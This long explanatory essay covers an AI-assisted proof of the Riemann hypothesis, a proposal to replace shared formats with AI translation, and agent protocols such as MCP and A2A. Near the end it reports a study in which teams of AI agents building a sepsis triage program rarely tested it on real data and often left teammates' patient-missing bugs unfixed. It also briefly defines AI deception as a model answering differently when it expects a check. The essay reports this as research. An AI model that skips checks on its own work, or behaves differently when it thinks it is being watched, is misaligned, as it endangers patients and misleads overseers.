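One of Calegari's readers pointed out that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages by many authors, and mathematicians accept it. But specialists wrote those pages and understood their own parts, so someone understood each part. On 20 November there were parts of the Riemann proof that perhaps nobody understood.

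Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, also claims to have proved the generalised hypothesis, in a 940-page manuscript written without AI. The president of the American Mathematical Society announced it on the same day as Alpöge's. Masullo has the opposite problem, because he can presumably explain his reasoning but nobody has yet established that it is correct.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

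Hardly any mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Hindustan Times, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told the New York Times that they really wanted to know why it was true. Many theorems already assumed the hypothesis, and a proof makes them all unconditional. But mathematicians lacked a new idea that they could use on other problems. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that people prize such problems partly because solving them seems to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

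Tao uses the word "penumbra" for the knowledge that surrounds a proof. A person who spends years on a theorem learns which approaches fail and why, and which steps matter and which are routine. Some of this knowledge reaches the reader, if only through the way the author arranges the paper. Tao points out that a machine-generated proof can pass every check and still lack this knowledge. Naur made much the same point about programs.

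In a 2026 lecture, Tao divided mathematical work into generating a proof, checking it, explaining it, helping other mathematicians absorb it, and making it part of theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't manage the others alone. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his proposal that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Events in the weeks after the announcement partly support his view. AI also helped explain the proof, but people directed that work, and they are still far from being able to teach the proof.

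The topologist William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only one means to it. He compared the demand for answers to what happens when people new to computers print the first 10,000 primes and then realise they have no use for the list.

Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject, although it still had plenty of interesting questions. Thurston thought this was partly because his papers recorded his results without passing on how he thought. In his next field he spent much more time teaching people his methods, and the field flourished.

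His story suggests that fast machine-made proofs carry a risk neither Conrad nor Calegari mentions. If AI keeps settling a field's main questions with proofs that teach nothing, young mathematicians may not stay to find better ones. The Riemann hypothesis has had the opposite effect so far, but people were bound to be curious about it.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to confirm that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest map that needed five colours. No such smallest map can exist, so no map needs five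 colours.

Many mathematicians disliked the computer proof of the four colour theorem because nobody could check the computer's work by hand. Thurston thought that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people still wanted to understand why it was true. In the 1990s other mathematicians cut the number of arrangements to be checked to 633, which is still too many to check comfortably by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier dealt with the doubts by completing a formal proof in Coq, a proof checker, but this did not give anyone a simpler reason why four colours are enough.

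Appel and Haken understood their whole strategy and left the computer only a long series of similar cases, much as a pupil who has worked out how to solve a problem uses a calculator for the arithmetic. Claude supplied some of the ideas in Alpöge's proof, so he knew less about it than Appel and Haken knew about theirs.

The Riemann proof may nonetheless become easier to understand, because it contains ideas that people can extract, such as Holtz's reduction and the conflict between divisibility and size. Rubinstein and Slijepčević made more progress in two weeks than one would expect if the proof were only a huge list of cases. By contrast, nobody has found a short idea behind the 633 arrangements in half a century, and perhaps there isn't one.

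### Fields without a proof checker

Mathematicians could accept Claude's proof before they understood it because Lean could check every step. The Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable. If a model recommends a drug dose, software can check the arithmetic, but the recommendation also depends on how well the patient's kidneys work, which can't be derived from axioms. A doctor who can't follow the model's reasoning has to rely on its past record, as the accountants did with their software.

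Programmers are in between, because they can use Lean only once somebody has written an exact specification. Experts had already agreed on a one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A specification for a payroll system would have to include tax rules, exceptions and the company's definition of overtime. People would probably make more mistakes writing it than number theorists made defining the zeta function.

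A delay in understanding also matters less in mathematics. If it takes ten years to find a good explanation of the Riemann proof, the theorem will still be true and nobody will have been harmed. But an engineer who doesn't know why an alloy is strong may not learn the temperature at which it weakens until a part breaks.

Other fields do have ways to establish that something works before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. A randomized trial can show that a treatment helps without showing why, whether a person or an AI suggested it. But a trial may take years and put patients at risk, and its result is an average for people like those who took part. A doctor treating someone much older or sicker has to judge whether the result still applies, which is easier if the doctor knows how the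 drug works.

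## A proposal to replace shared formats with AI translation

Lean could settle whether the Riemann proof was correct because mathematicians had already agreed on a formal language and on one statement of the hypothesis. Strangers rely on agreements like this, from file formats to the calendar, to work together, but they also have to fit what they mean into a form someone else chose. The researcher Sahil and several collaborators argue on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, that AI translation will soon make many shared formats unnecessary. They call the proposal "live theory" because theories, documents and programs would adapt to each user. Their group, Groundless, goes further on its website, saying "We no longer need centralized standards".

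### The argument

To email 300 people an invitation to a conference, an organiser can write a template that begins "Dear {name}" and let a program fill in the names. *Autostructures*, a call for volunteers to work on the proposal, describes an alternative in which the organiser writes a prompt and an AI composes a different email to each person, with the same purpose but no shared template. The call adds that nobody should actually want such emails. "Autostructuring" means having AI produce a structure, such as each of these emails, at the moment someone needs it.

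The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Until now, an idea or product could reach many people only if somebody copied it in a fixed form, such as the code of a website or an equation.
2. AI is becoming so cheap, fast and reliable that companies will build it into almost everything.
3. This AI can turn an informal wish into a formal structure, such as a working program, on demand.
4. It can also translate between one person's structure and another's.
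5. People will therefore need fewer shared formats, since each can keep their own and let AI translate.

The first premise is true of most software, but it is too strong in general, because songs and recipes have spread widely even as people changed them. For the second, Sahil compares the telegraph with the video call. Both send messages over a distance, but people could attend school or hold a job by video only once sending messages had become extremely cheap and fast. The third is already largely true, because AI coding assistants have made it practical for one person to make programs for their own use. *What if not agency* reports that Sahil calls such programs "soloware".

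Sahil also expected AI to be only moderately intelligent while this happened, with people supplying the insights and AI the details. Claude's part in the Riemann proof suggests that AI has already gone beyond that. More capable AI should make better translations, so this doesn't weaken the main argument, but it makes that division of labour less likely. The fourth premise is the hardest to judge, and the proposal's two main examples both depend on it.

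### A line above the text

Nearly every word processor offers bold, italics and underlining. *Autostructures* gives the example of someone who also wants an "overline" style, with a line above the text. Suppose Ana uses it to mark claims she hasn't checked. AI can add the style to her word processor, but when she sends the document to Ben, his program doesn't recognise it, his fonts may not support it, and he doesn't know what it means. The makers of word processors could add overlining to their shared standard, but if they did this for every style a user wanted, every program would have to support thousands of styles that hardly anyone used.

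With AI translation, the standard can stay as it is. An AI detects that Ben's program has no overline and shows him an underline instead. This works if Ben only needs to see which sentences Ana marked. But if Ben underlines things for emphasis, he will mistake her least reliable claims for her most important ones. To avoid this, the AI has to take into account why Ana overlines and what underlining means to Ben. It might then use a grey background or add a note. It also has to translate Ben's changes back without turning the underlines he adds to his own sentences into overlines on Ana's screen.

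A good model could probably translate between two people's formats, but that would take more work than drawing an overline, which is all a web browser has to do. The standard for styling web pages has included overlines since the 1990s. Because somebody once proposed them, anyone can now use them without AI.

### A calendar without shared weeks

Sahil asks why people should still organise their lives around weeks and months inherited from the ancient world, when a community might prefer to follow the moon, the tides or the migration of whales. He anticipates the objection that parents have to follow the shared week to feed their children, and that a pilot has to turn up when the passengers do.

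Sahil proposes a replacement for Calendly, a program for booking meetings. People would send out "prayers", his word for honest messages about what they want that leave the details to AI. For example, someone might be open to meeting people for several weeks, and Sahil might want about 26 minutes with that person to discuss eating durian. AI would match the two wishes and bring them together, so that each would feel lucky to have run into the other. Anyone who needed precision could put exact conditions in the prayer.

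Suppose Ana lives on the coast and meets people at low tide, while Ben has only Thursday mornings free. Low tide comes about 50 minutes later each day. If it falls at 8:00 on Monday morning, it falls at about 10:30 on Thursday, and the AI can arrange a meeting then. A week later, Thursday's low tides fall at about 3:55 in the morning and 4:20 in the afternoon, so the AI has to find another day or ask one of them to compromise. Neither has to learn the other's calendar. But the AI can compare the calendars only by putting both on one timeline of hours and minutes, so Ana and Ben still share a format, even if they never see it.

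A shared week also lets people schedule a recurring meeting once. Ben can tell twelve colleagues to come every Thursday at ten, and nobody has to negotiate again. It gives people the same days off, too. In 1929 the Soviet Union introduced a five-day week with staggered rest days so that factories could run without a break. Workers complained that they were never free at the same time as their families, and within a few years the government restored a common day of rest. An AI could have told those workers when their relatives were free, but they would still have had to work on those days.

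### Theories written as prompts

An equation is also a shared format. A researcher writes what many cases have in common as a formula with variables, and other people apply it by putting in their own values. In *Live Conversational Threads*, Adiga argues that this method throws away whatever is special to each case. Live theory would replace the formula with a "theory-prompt", an informal description of an insight from which AI would write different definitions and equations for each use.

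Adiga's example is deception by AI models, which researchers have struggled to define. AI might give someone who studies the inside of a model a definition that compares what the model represents as true with what it outputs. It might give someone who tests models from outside a definition that compares a model's answers when it expects a check with its answers when it doesn't. These definitions have different variables, so changing a value in one couldn't produce the other. The economists Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning already do something similar by hand. They explain inflation as a conflict over relative prices and develop that idea in several economic models instead of a single general one.

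Adiga also cites Terence Tao's observation that experienced mathematicians reason largely by intuition and then translate their ideas, "possibly incorrectly", into formal language. An AI translating a theory-prompt could make the same kind of mistake. As with the Riemann hypothesis, Lean could check any resulting proof but not whether the definitions expressed the original insight. Somebody would have to judge that for each new use of a theory-prompt. Adiga says the relevance of the generated definitions is very important, and a colleague is working on a separate tool to assess it.

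A fixed equation can also be shown to be wrong. Newton used one law of gravity for a falling apple and the planets, so a planet that strayed from its predicted path would count against the law everywhere. If AI had written one equation for apples and another for planets, astronomers could have blamed the translation and kept the theory. This matters less for deception, because researchers have no single law of deception to test. Live theory is most convincing for loose concepts like deception and much less convincing for physics.

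### Automation and the dancer

Sahil avoids the word "automation" because people use it for two opposite states. A tired person may agree to a request without taking it in. An absorbed dancer doesn't think about the steps either, but notices more of the music than a beginner does. Sahil suggests calling the dancer's state "competence". The operations that Whitehead says we perform without thinking could involve either state.

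The distinction explains why Sahil's group hopes that handing over details will free people. Groundless criticizes how people adapt to their machines, for example by choosing a seat near a socket or avoiding places without network coverage. People also have to adapt to forms and file formats. If AI fitted people's intentions into these systems, people could pay more attention to one another, much as the dancer does to the music.

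But dancers can stop thinking about their steps because they have practised them for years. Adiga gives the similar example of the basketball player Stephen Curry, who sometimes celebrates a long shot before the ball goes in. Someone who leaves the translation to AI gets the dancer's freedom from detail without the practice. The airline pilots whose minds wandered when the autopilot was on were more like the tired person who says yes than like the dancer. Sahil could answer that the AI should be attentive instead of the person, but then the AI would have the dancer's skill and the person would only be relying on it.

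Sahil's collaborators know about this danger. Adiga warns that people who treat AI as an answering machine become passive and trust it too much, and *Autostructures* insists that craftsmanship should not be automated away. Neither offers evidence that the new interfaces prevent this.

### What people lose without a common version

Sahil imagines someone who joins a video meeting ten minutes late, after an AI replica has been standing in for them. They first watch a short generated version of what they missed. If the replica said something they disagree with, everyone else sees a generated scene in which the replica corrects itself. People would get the information they needed without interrupting the meeting, but they would have attended slightly different meetings. If another participant later insisted that the latecomer had promised to pay for the venue, the two would have no shared experience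 to settle the dispute.

Abram Demski, a researcher who works with Sahil, preferred this example to one in which friends watch different films and AI translates their remarks. He thought people would judge a meeting by its usefulness, but would be disturbed to find they weren't really watching a film together. He still described the general idea as "severely mediated reality".

A common format also exposes mistakes. People noticed the accounting firm's errors because balance sheets didn't match. If the firm, its clients and the tax agency had each used a private format, an AI that tried to make every version clear to its reader might have hidden the mismatch.

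Translation can introduce errors, and readers who see only their own version are unlikely to notice them. Ana has no reason to suspect that Ben has mistaken her doubtful claims for important ones, because her screen looks right. The AI could let everyone open the original, just as some treaties name one language version that settles disputes. This would be a sensible precaution, but Ana and Ben would then have a shared version again, which both would need to be able to read.

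The translator may also become harder to replace than the formats. According to *Autostructures*, people could keep using rival messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp while AI agents built bridges between them. People would no longer have to stay on an app just because their friends used it, which would be a real gain. But everyone would depend on the bridges, and if one company's model ran most of them, that company could affect how millions of people understood each other. The number of possible translations would also grow much faster than the number of formats.

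Adiga hopes that people will come to use AI as they use the internet, without thinking about how it works. People can use the internet this way partly because its rules are public and an engineer can test whether a device follows them. No comparable rules define a correct paraphrase. Adiga adds in a footnote that some people must constantly check the technology's inner workings. That is the right requirement, but the proposal doesn't explain who would do the checking or how they would keep the necessary skill.

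Sahil's collaborators expect some fixed structures to remain. *Visualizing a Platform for Live World Models*, which describes one of their prototypes, compares software to grammar. People can break many grammatical rules and still make sense, but they need some of them to express a precise meaning. This is much more plausible than the slogan about no longer needing standards, but the group still has the difficult job of deciding which structures to keep.

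### Whether sensitivity to context is care

The posts often describe the proposed AI as "sensitive", meaning that it responds to each person's situation. Chris Leong, a commenter, asked whether this had much to do with making AI safe. He wrote that a superintelligent AI with bad goals would also be extremely sensitive to context, but would use that sensitivity for its own ends.

In a reply listed in *All of Sahil's Comments + Replies*, Sahil agreed that such an AI could greatly increase the risks of abuse, isolation and dependence. He wrote that a personalised torture chamber would probably be much worse than a standard one. But he was using "sensitive" the way we would to describe a friend. He defined being sensitive to something as responding to its meaning with caring action, so an AI driven only by its own goals would be insensitive to yours.

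Leong accepted the definition but wanted another word, perhaps "adaptability", for responding to context without caring. He also pointed out that understanding a value is different from holding it, since a person can know exactly what you mean by "good" and do the opposite.

Leong's distinction shows a gap in the argument. The premises about cheap, fast AI support only adaptability. A swindler could use the same tools to write each victim a different letter, which would work better the more the AI knew about that victim. Sahil can define sensitivity to include care, but then he needs a separate reason to expect that the AI people actually get will be sensitive. He says later work will address this. Leong offered a more modest case for live theory, suggesting that AI safety researchers formed many of their ideas before they expected language models and may have underrated how well these models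 can fill in informal definitions.

In another exchange, under *Autostructures*, a reader complained that they couldn't tell whether the call for volunteers was advertising a scholarship, a fellowship or an internship. An organiser replied that the dates were behind a link and the group size was under one of the headings. The reader answered that this was an annoying amount of work for basic facts, and that they would normally have clicked away. They could have had an AI assistant find the facts, as the proposal recommends, but an opening line with the type of programme, the dates and the number of places would have saved every reader the trouble.

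### Interfaces negotiated afresh each time

*Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) is the closest technical version of these ideas. It proposes that AI agents agree on a new interface for each job and discard it afterwards.

In the proposal's example, a storm has closed a port. A shipping company's agent asks the routing software for another way to deliver a container, but the software can only return "Route Unavailable". Under the proposed protocol, the agent would instead send out a request, for example to deliver the container within 200 kilometres of the port while balancing cost, time and quality. A language model would score how well other agents' declared abilities fit the request, and the suitable ones would make offers. Several agents could each offer part of the solution, but no work would start until they had agreed on the whole plan. After the job,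 a final message would cancel every agreement and permission.

The model's score can also take past performance into account. If *s* is how well an agent fits the request, *ρ* is its record, and both run from 0 to 1, its adjusted score is

*s*′ = *α* × *s* + (1 − *α*) × *ρ*,

where *α* sets how much the fit matters. Suppose that *α* is 0.7. A warehouse with a fit of 0.9 and a record of 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with a fit of 0.8 and a record of 0.9 scores 0.83. The second comes out ahead, although its description matches the request less well.

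The agents also have to agree on what the request means. Correa de Sá and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty as entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where each *p* is the probability of one interpretation. If "quality" has four equally likely meanings, the entropy is 2 bits, and ruling out two of them reduces it to 1 bit. That just meets the paper's example of a threshold for success, a 50 percent reduction. Yet an agent choosing between the two remaining meanings would still have an even chance of being wrong. Designers can set a stricter threshold, but entropy measures only how certain the agents are. If both are certain of the same wrong meaning, the entropy is zero.

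If the agents can't reduce the uncertainty enough within a set number of rounds, they try a simpler request or fall back on a small vocabulary that everyone agreed on in advance. The protocol fixes this vocabulary and the types of message, such as requests, offers and acceptances, and requires all messages to be in JSON, a standard text format. Because the agents already agree on what counts as an offer, they can negotiate new terms for every container. Existing protocols for AI agents also differ in how much they leave open to negotiation.

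Correa de Sá and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that temporary interfaces leave no technical debt. Nobody has to maintain the interfaces themselves, but somebody still has to maintain the protocol, the fallback vocabulary and the model that scores the agents. A company that places the same order every morning would also have to negotiate it each time. The researchers acknowledge that fixed interfaces may work better for stable, routine tasks, and that temporary ones are unsuitable where a system needs strict limits on delay or guarantees of safety. Their example design also relies on a central coordinator. An agent can prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, but not that it has a truck available.

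The design would partly address the problem of accountability by recording each request, the terms the agents negotiated, the policies that applied and the outcome. People in a dispute could then consult one record, even if the interface no longer existed. They would need to treat the recorded reasons for choosing one agent over another with caution, because a language model would have written them.

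### What exists so far

*Liquid Interfaces* contains no experiments and leaves implementation to later work. Sahil's group has built more, though mostly demonstrations. *Autostructures* reports ten prototypes from its first round in 2025, while Groundless lists eight from that round and three from a later fellowship.

Adiga's tool, one of the three, is an early version that people can try. It follows a conversation and shows how the threads relate. Users can mark a promising idea and have AI turn it into formal mathematics for a particular context. Adiga expects the validity and quality of the mathematics to improve, so users shouldn't rely on it yet.

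The prototype in *Visualizing a Platform for Live World Models* works with causal diagrams, in which arrows show how one thing affects another. A psychologist can have AI translate a neuroscientist's diagram into terms from psychology, or connect a useful part of it to their own diagram. The paper says that such a combination can be proved correct only under rigid conditions, and that the accuracy of the automatic version varies. The AI translates the labels and helps to connect the parts, but the users still share a format, because every model in the prototype is a causal diagram.

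The calendar is still a thought experiment, and none of the published prototypes translates private text styles between ordinary word processors. Researchers don't yet exchange theory-prompts in place of theories. A simple experiment could test the central claim by having pairs of people plan an event from documents that contain a few deliberate contradictions. Half of the pairs would share one format. In the other half, each person would use their own format while AI translated between them. The researchers could then compare how quickly the pairs finished and how many contradictions they found.

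## The protocols that AI agents run on

The shipping agents in *Liquid Interfaces* could bargain over each container only because they already shared message types and a text format. AI agents that do real work today depend on many more such agreements. People made most of them before language models existed, but made some of the most important ones in the past two years.

### Buying a train ticket

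Suppose a traveller tells her AI agent to book a seat from Paris to Lyon on Friday for less than €80. The agent's software looks up the numerical address for the rail company's domain name. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries data in small packets to the computer at that address. The two computers then set up an encrypted connection using Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also lets the agent's software confirm that it has reached the rail company and not an impostor. Requests and replies travel over this connection in HTTP format, which web browsers also use.

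The traveller would use the same layers if she bought the ticket herself, but an agent may use two more. The agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to learn that the company's server can search for trains and book seats, and to send it the details. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the seller cryptographic evidence that the traveller agreed to pay, and a card network moves the money. More than 60 payment and financial organisations supported AP2 by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

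| Layer | What it does for the ticket | Who built it | Who looks after it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP | Carries data between the computers | Vint Cerf, Robert Kahn and colleagues, from 1973 | The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the rules, and regional registries hand out addresses |
| TLS | Encrypts the data and identifies the server | Netscape, in the 1990s, under the name SSL | The IETF |
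| HTTP | Carries requests and replies | Tim Berners-Lee at CERN, around 1990 | The IETF |
| MCP | Lets the agent find and use the booking tools | Two engineers at Anthropic, in 2024 | The project's maintainers, within the Agentic AI Foundation |
| AP2 | Records the traveller's consent to pay | Google and payment companies, in 2025 | Google, PayPal and other companies |

The IETF is an open association of engineers that anyone can join. Few people who buy tickets have heard of it, and they don't need to until a problem in one of the protocol layers reaches them. If the rail company forgets to renew the certificate that proves its identity, the TLS connection fails, and even a more capable agent can't make the purchase safe until someone who knows what a certificate is renews it.

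### The Model Context Protocol

Because MCP is a shared protocol, the rail company can run a single program, called an MCP server, that any compatible agent can use. Otherwise it would have to write separate connections for ChatGPT, Claude and each new assistant.

The agent's software first requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an exact list of inputs, such as the origin, destination and date for a train search. The model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The software sends these to the server as structured text and passes the reply to the model, which might then pick a €64 train and call the booking tool.

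MCP standardizes how a model calls a tool, but not what the tool does. One rail company may call its search "find_trains" and another "timetable", and a model can use both because it reads their descriptions. To that extent, AI has already achieved the aim of live theory, since nobody had to agree on a standard vocabulary for train bookings. But a vague description can mislead the model. If a tool called "reserve" charges the card immediately and this isn't in its description, the traveller may pay for a train she only wanted to hold.

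In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) recount that David Soria Parra proposed MCP to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024. Anthropic released it that November for anyone to use. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software. The new foundation began with three projects: MCP, a program for running agents from the payments company Block, and OpenAI's format for giving agents instructions about a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic said that MCP's governance would stay the same, so its maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol. Some of them work outside Anthropic, and more than 2,500 people have contributed. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, jointly designed an extension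 that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation.

The maintainers made their largest revision to MCP in July 2026. Until then, a server often had to store earlier requests from the same agent, so a company with 50 machines had to send each agent back to the same machine or share the stored data among them. Now each request carries everything needed to answer it, so any machine can handle it. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) also describes a new promise to announce the removal of any feature at least twelve months in advance. This begins to give MCP the stability that programmers expect of a compiler.

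MCP's software kits had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with about 90 million in November 2025. Automated systems download a package again each time they rebuild a program, so the number of downloads is not the number of people or purchases. Actual use has also grown quickly. ChatGPT users' agents called MCP tools 98 times as often in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), though such a large increase usually means the starting figure was small.

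### Agent2Agent

MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents, which can take on a whole task and ask questions about it. If a strike cancels the Friday trains, the traveller's agent might hand the problem to a travel company's agent. The travel company publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. The company can sign the card cryptographically so that others can verify who issued it. The traveller's agent reads the card, sends the task and receives the result. The two agents can run on different models, and neither has access to the other's memory.

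Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. In August 2026 A2A moved into the same foundation as MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists more than 150 supporting organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Google. A company can declare support for a protocol without using it much, so better evidence of use is that Huawei made A2A the standard link between the assistant built into its phones' operating system and the agents inside apps.

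In September 2026 OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for running companies' agents. The newsletter article *Ungovernable By Definition* points out that all three adopted MCP, though they use different processors and models and operate under different rules about data. None of them had to get a licence from Anthropic or pass a test.

### Why people keep to a shared rule

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) why rivals would settle on the same rule. In one of his examples, the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because the line was busy if both rang. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back. It would have worked just as well if the person who was called had always rung back instead.

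Lewis counts a regularity in what people do as a convention if nearly everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that people would have preferred to follow if the others had. All this must be common knowledge, so that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

When a phone call drops, the two people on it need to know which of them will call back, however clever they are. Two AI agents have the same problem.

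Lewis's account also explains why a better rule can fail to replace a worse one. Suppose a company gains 1 unit from each partner it can reach with the old protocol and 1.2 from each it can reach with a new one. If a share *s* of its partners has switched, and each uses only one protocol, then switching pays when

1.2 × *s* > 1 × (1 − *s*),

which means that *s* must be above about 45 percent. Even a protocol twice as good needs a third of the partners to have moved already. A company can avoid the risk by running both, but then it pays for two systems, and while few others have switched it gains almost nothing in return.

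### The internet's narrow waist

Engineers often draw the internet as an hourglass. The many ways to move data, such as fibre, Wi-Fi and satellite links, are at the bottom, and the many things people do with it, such as video calls and email, are at the top. Everything passes through the Internet Protocol (IP) at the narrow waist. If each application had to handle each kind of link, 20 kinds of link and 1,000 applications would need 20,000 pairings. With IP in the middle, they need only 1,020 connections to IP. IP can fill this role because it tries to deliver each packet but doesn't guarantee that the packet will arrive, so almost any kind of link can carry it.

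So much now depends on the waist that it has become very hard to replace, though engineers did it once. The first protocol of the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, allowed only 256 addresses. *IPv6* (Huston, 2026) recounts how, on 1 January 1983, the network's operators shut down every machine and restarted it with a new protocol. That protocol, now called IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses. By 1990 engineers could see that these would run out too, and in 1998 the IETF published a full specification of IPv6, which has enough addresses for any conceivable number of devices.

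Nobody could order the whole internet to restart by then. An IPv6-only machine also can't talk directly to an IPv4-only one, so networks have to run both until nearly everyone has IPv6. Huston (2024) explains in *The IPv6 Transition* that IPv6 was no faster, more versatile or more secure than IPv4. Those who moved early therefore paid for a second system and got little for it, which is close to what Lewis's account predicts.

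Meanwhile, network address translation let people stay with IPv4. It lets a home router give many devices one shared address and keep track of which reply belongs to which device. Any network could install it without waiting for the others. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion addresses. This history gives reason to doubt that easy translation will do away with standards, because here it kept an old standard in use for decades. Translation also made software more complicated, since a program that connects two people directly may have to work out what kind of translation lies between them.

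The central supply of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. Jacobs's *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time* reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 reached 50.1 percent on 28 March 2026, then settled between 45 and 50 percent. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the worldwide figure at 42 percent, because APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, weights each country by its number of internet users. A straight line that Huston drew through the figures for 2020 to 2024 reached 100 percent in late 2045.

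The move to IPv6 goes faster where a few companies can decide for many others. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of the website hosts in one set of measurements now offer IPv6, largely because big hosting and cloud companies switched it on.

### A thousand systems that need to talk

The same arithmetic applies to AI translation. If *n* systems each have a private format, and every pair needs a translator, the number of translators is

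*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

Connecting 1,000 systems with a separate translator for each pair takes 1,000 × 999 / 2, or 499,500 translators. If they all use one standard, each system needs only one adapter between its own format and the standard, for a total of 1,000. Adding another system then takes one new adapter, compared with 1,000 new translators under the pairwise arrangement. When an existing system changes its format, one adapter may break instead of 999 translators.

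AI weakens this argument because a model can write a translator in minutes. Translators are also needed only between systems that exchange data. If each of the 1,000 systems exchanges data with only 20 others, 10,000 translators are enough. At a dollar each, they would cost $10,000, or $10 per system.

Errors are harder to get rid of. Suppose each translation keeps 99 percent of a message's meaning and the losses are independent. After ten translations the share that survives is

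0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

or about 90 percent. A train timetable could easily go through that many if it passed from the railway to a wholesaler, a travel website, a hotel group and several agents. With a shared standard, the first system converts the message once, the others pass it on unchanged, and the last converts it back, which leaves 98 percent.

When two systems deal with each other directly, however, private translation does better, since one translation keeps 99 percent and two conversions keep 98. It is therefore most attractive for a single exchange between two parties who can ask each other questions, and least attractive for long chains of strangers. A better model also helps, because ten translations at 99.9 percent per step keep 99 percent.

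But "90 percent of the meaning" is a loose idea, and it makes no sense for some messages. A card number with one wrong digit is useless. A cryptographic signature fails if a single character of the signed text changes, even if the meaning stays the same. An adapter written in ordinary code is also as consistent as a compiler, so developers can test it against the published standard and fix a mistake for good.

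### Whether AI-run systems need fixed protocols

The claim that AI will always depend on human protocols may mean that AI-run systems need some fixed protocols, that they need today's protocols, or that they need people to write their protocols. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

There is a strong case that AI agents need some fixed protocols. Two agents can negotiate almost anything once they are in contact, but each has to know in advance where to send the first message and how to recognise a reply. Encryption also needs a fixed protocol, because both sides must carry out exactly the same calculation. The claim applies mainly to systems with different owners, since a company whose agents all run on its own machines could change its internal formats every hour.

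In an experiment reported in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

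No program could both catch 95 percent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445. Staying within $1,000 meant treating at most 14 people, half the number who had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose how far to favour the patients over the budget.

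In each team, one agent acted as project manager, divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of the other agents. The teams' programs were much more dangerous than those written by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the two weakest.

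Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed less often that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem, especially if the cause was in a teammate's part. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though that figure relies on another AI model's judgment, from the transcripts, of what the agents had done.

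The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows estimates, across the models, of how many more of the sepsis cases the programs caught than the ordinary team did.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| A written safety specification | 15 |
| One agent named as safety lead, with power to change any part | 26 |
| The specification and the safety lead together | 32 |
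| A single agent instead of a team | 24 |

The combination was the only remedy that worked reliably for every model on this task. The specification alone helped some models much more than others, and peer review among the agents didn't close the gap. In a second task, building a program that recommends news articles, the combination was again the most reliable remedy, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models instead of the largest. A user therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on an older model above the single agent's.

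Naming a safety lead assigns responsibility, unlike a protocol such as MCP, which specifies how to exchange data. The agents had every chance to assign responsibility themselves in the group chat, but they didn't do so reliably. This counts against the hope that capable agents will work out whatever rules they need as they go along. The evidence is limited because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and each team consisted of copies of one model. Using a single agent where one is enough would also avoid the problem.

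### Whether they need today's protocols

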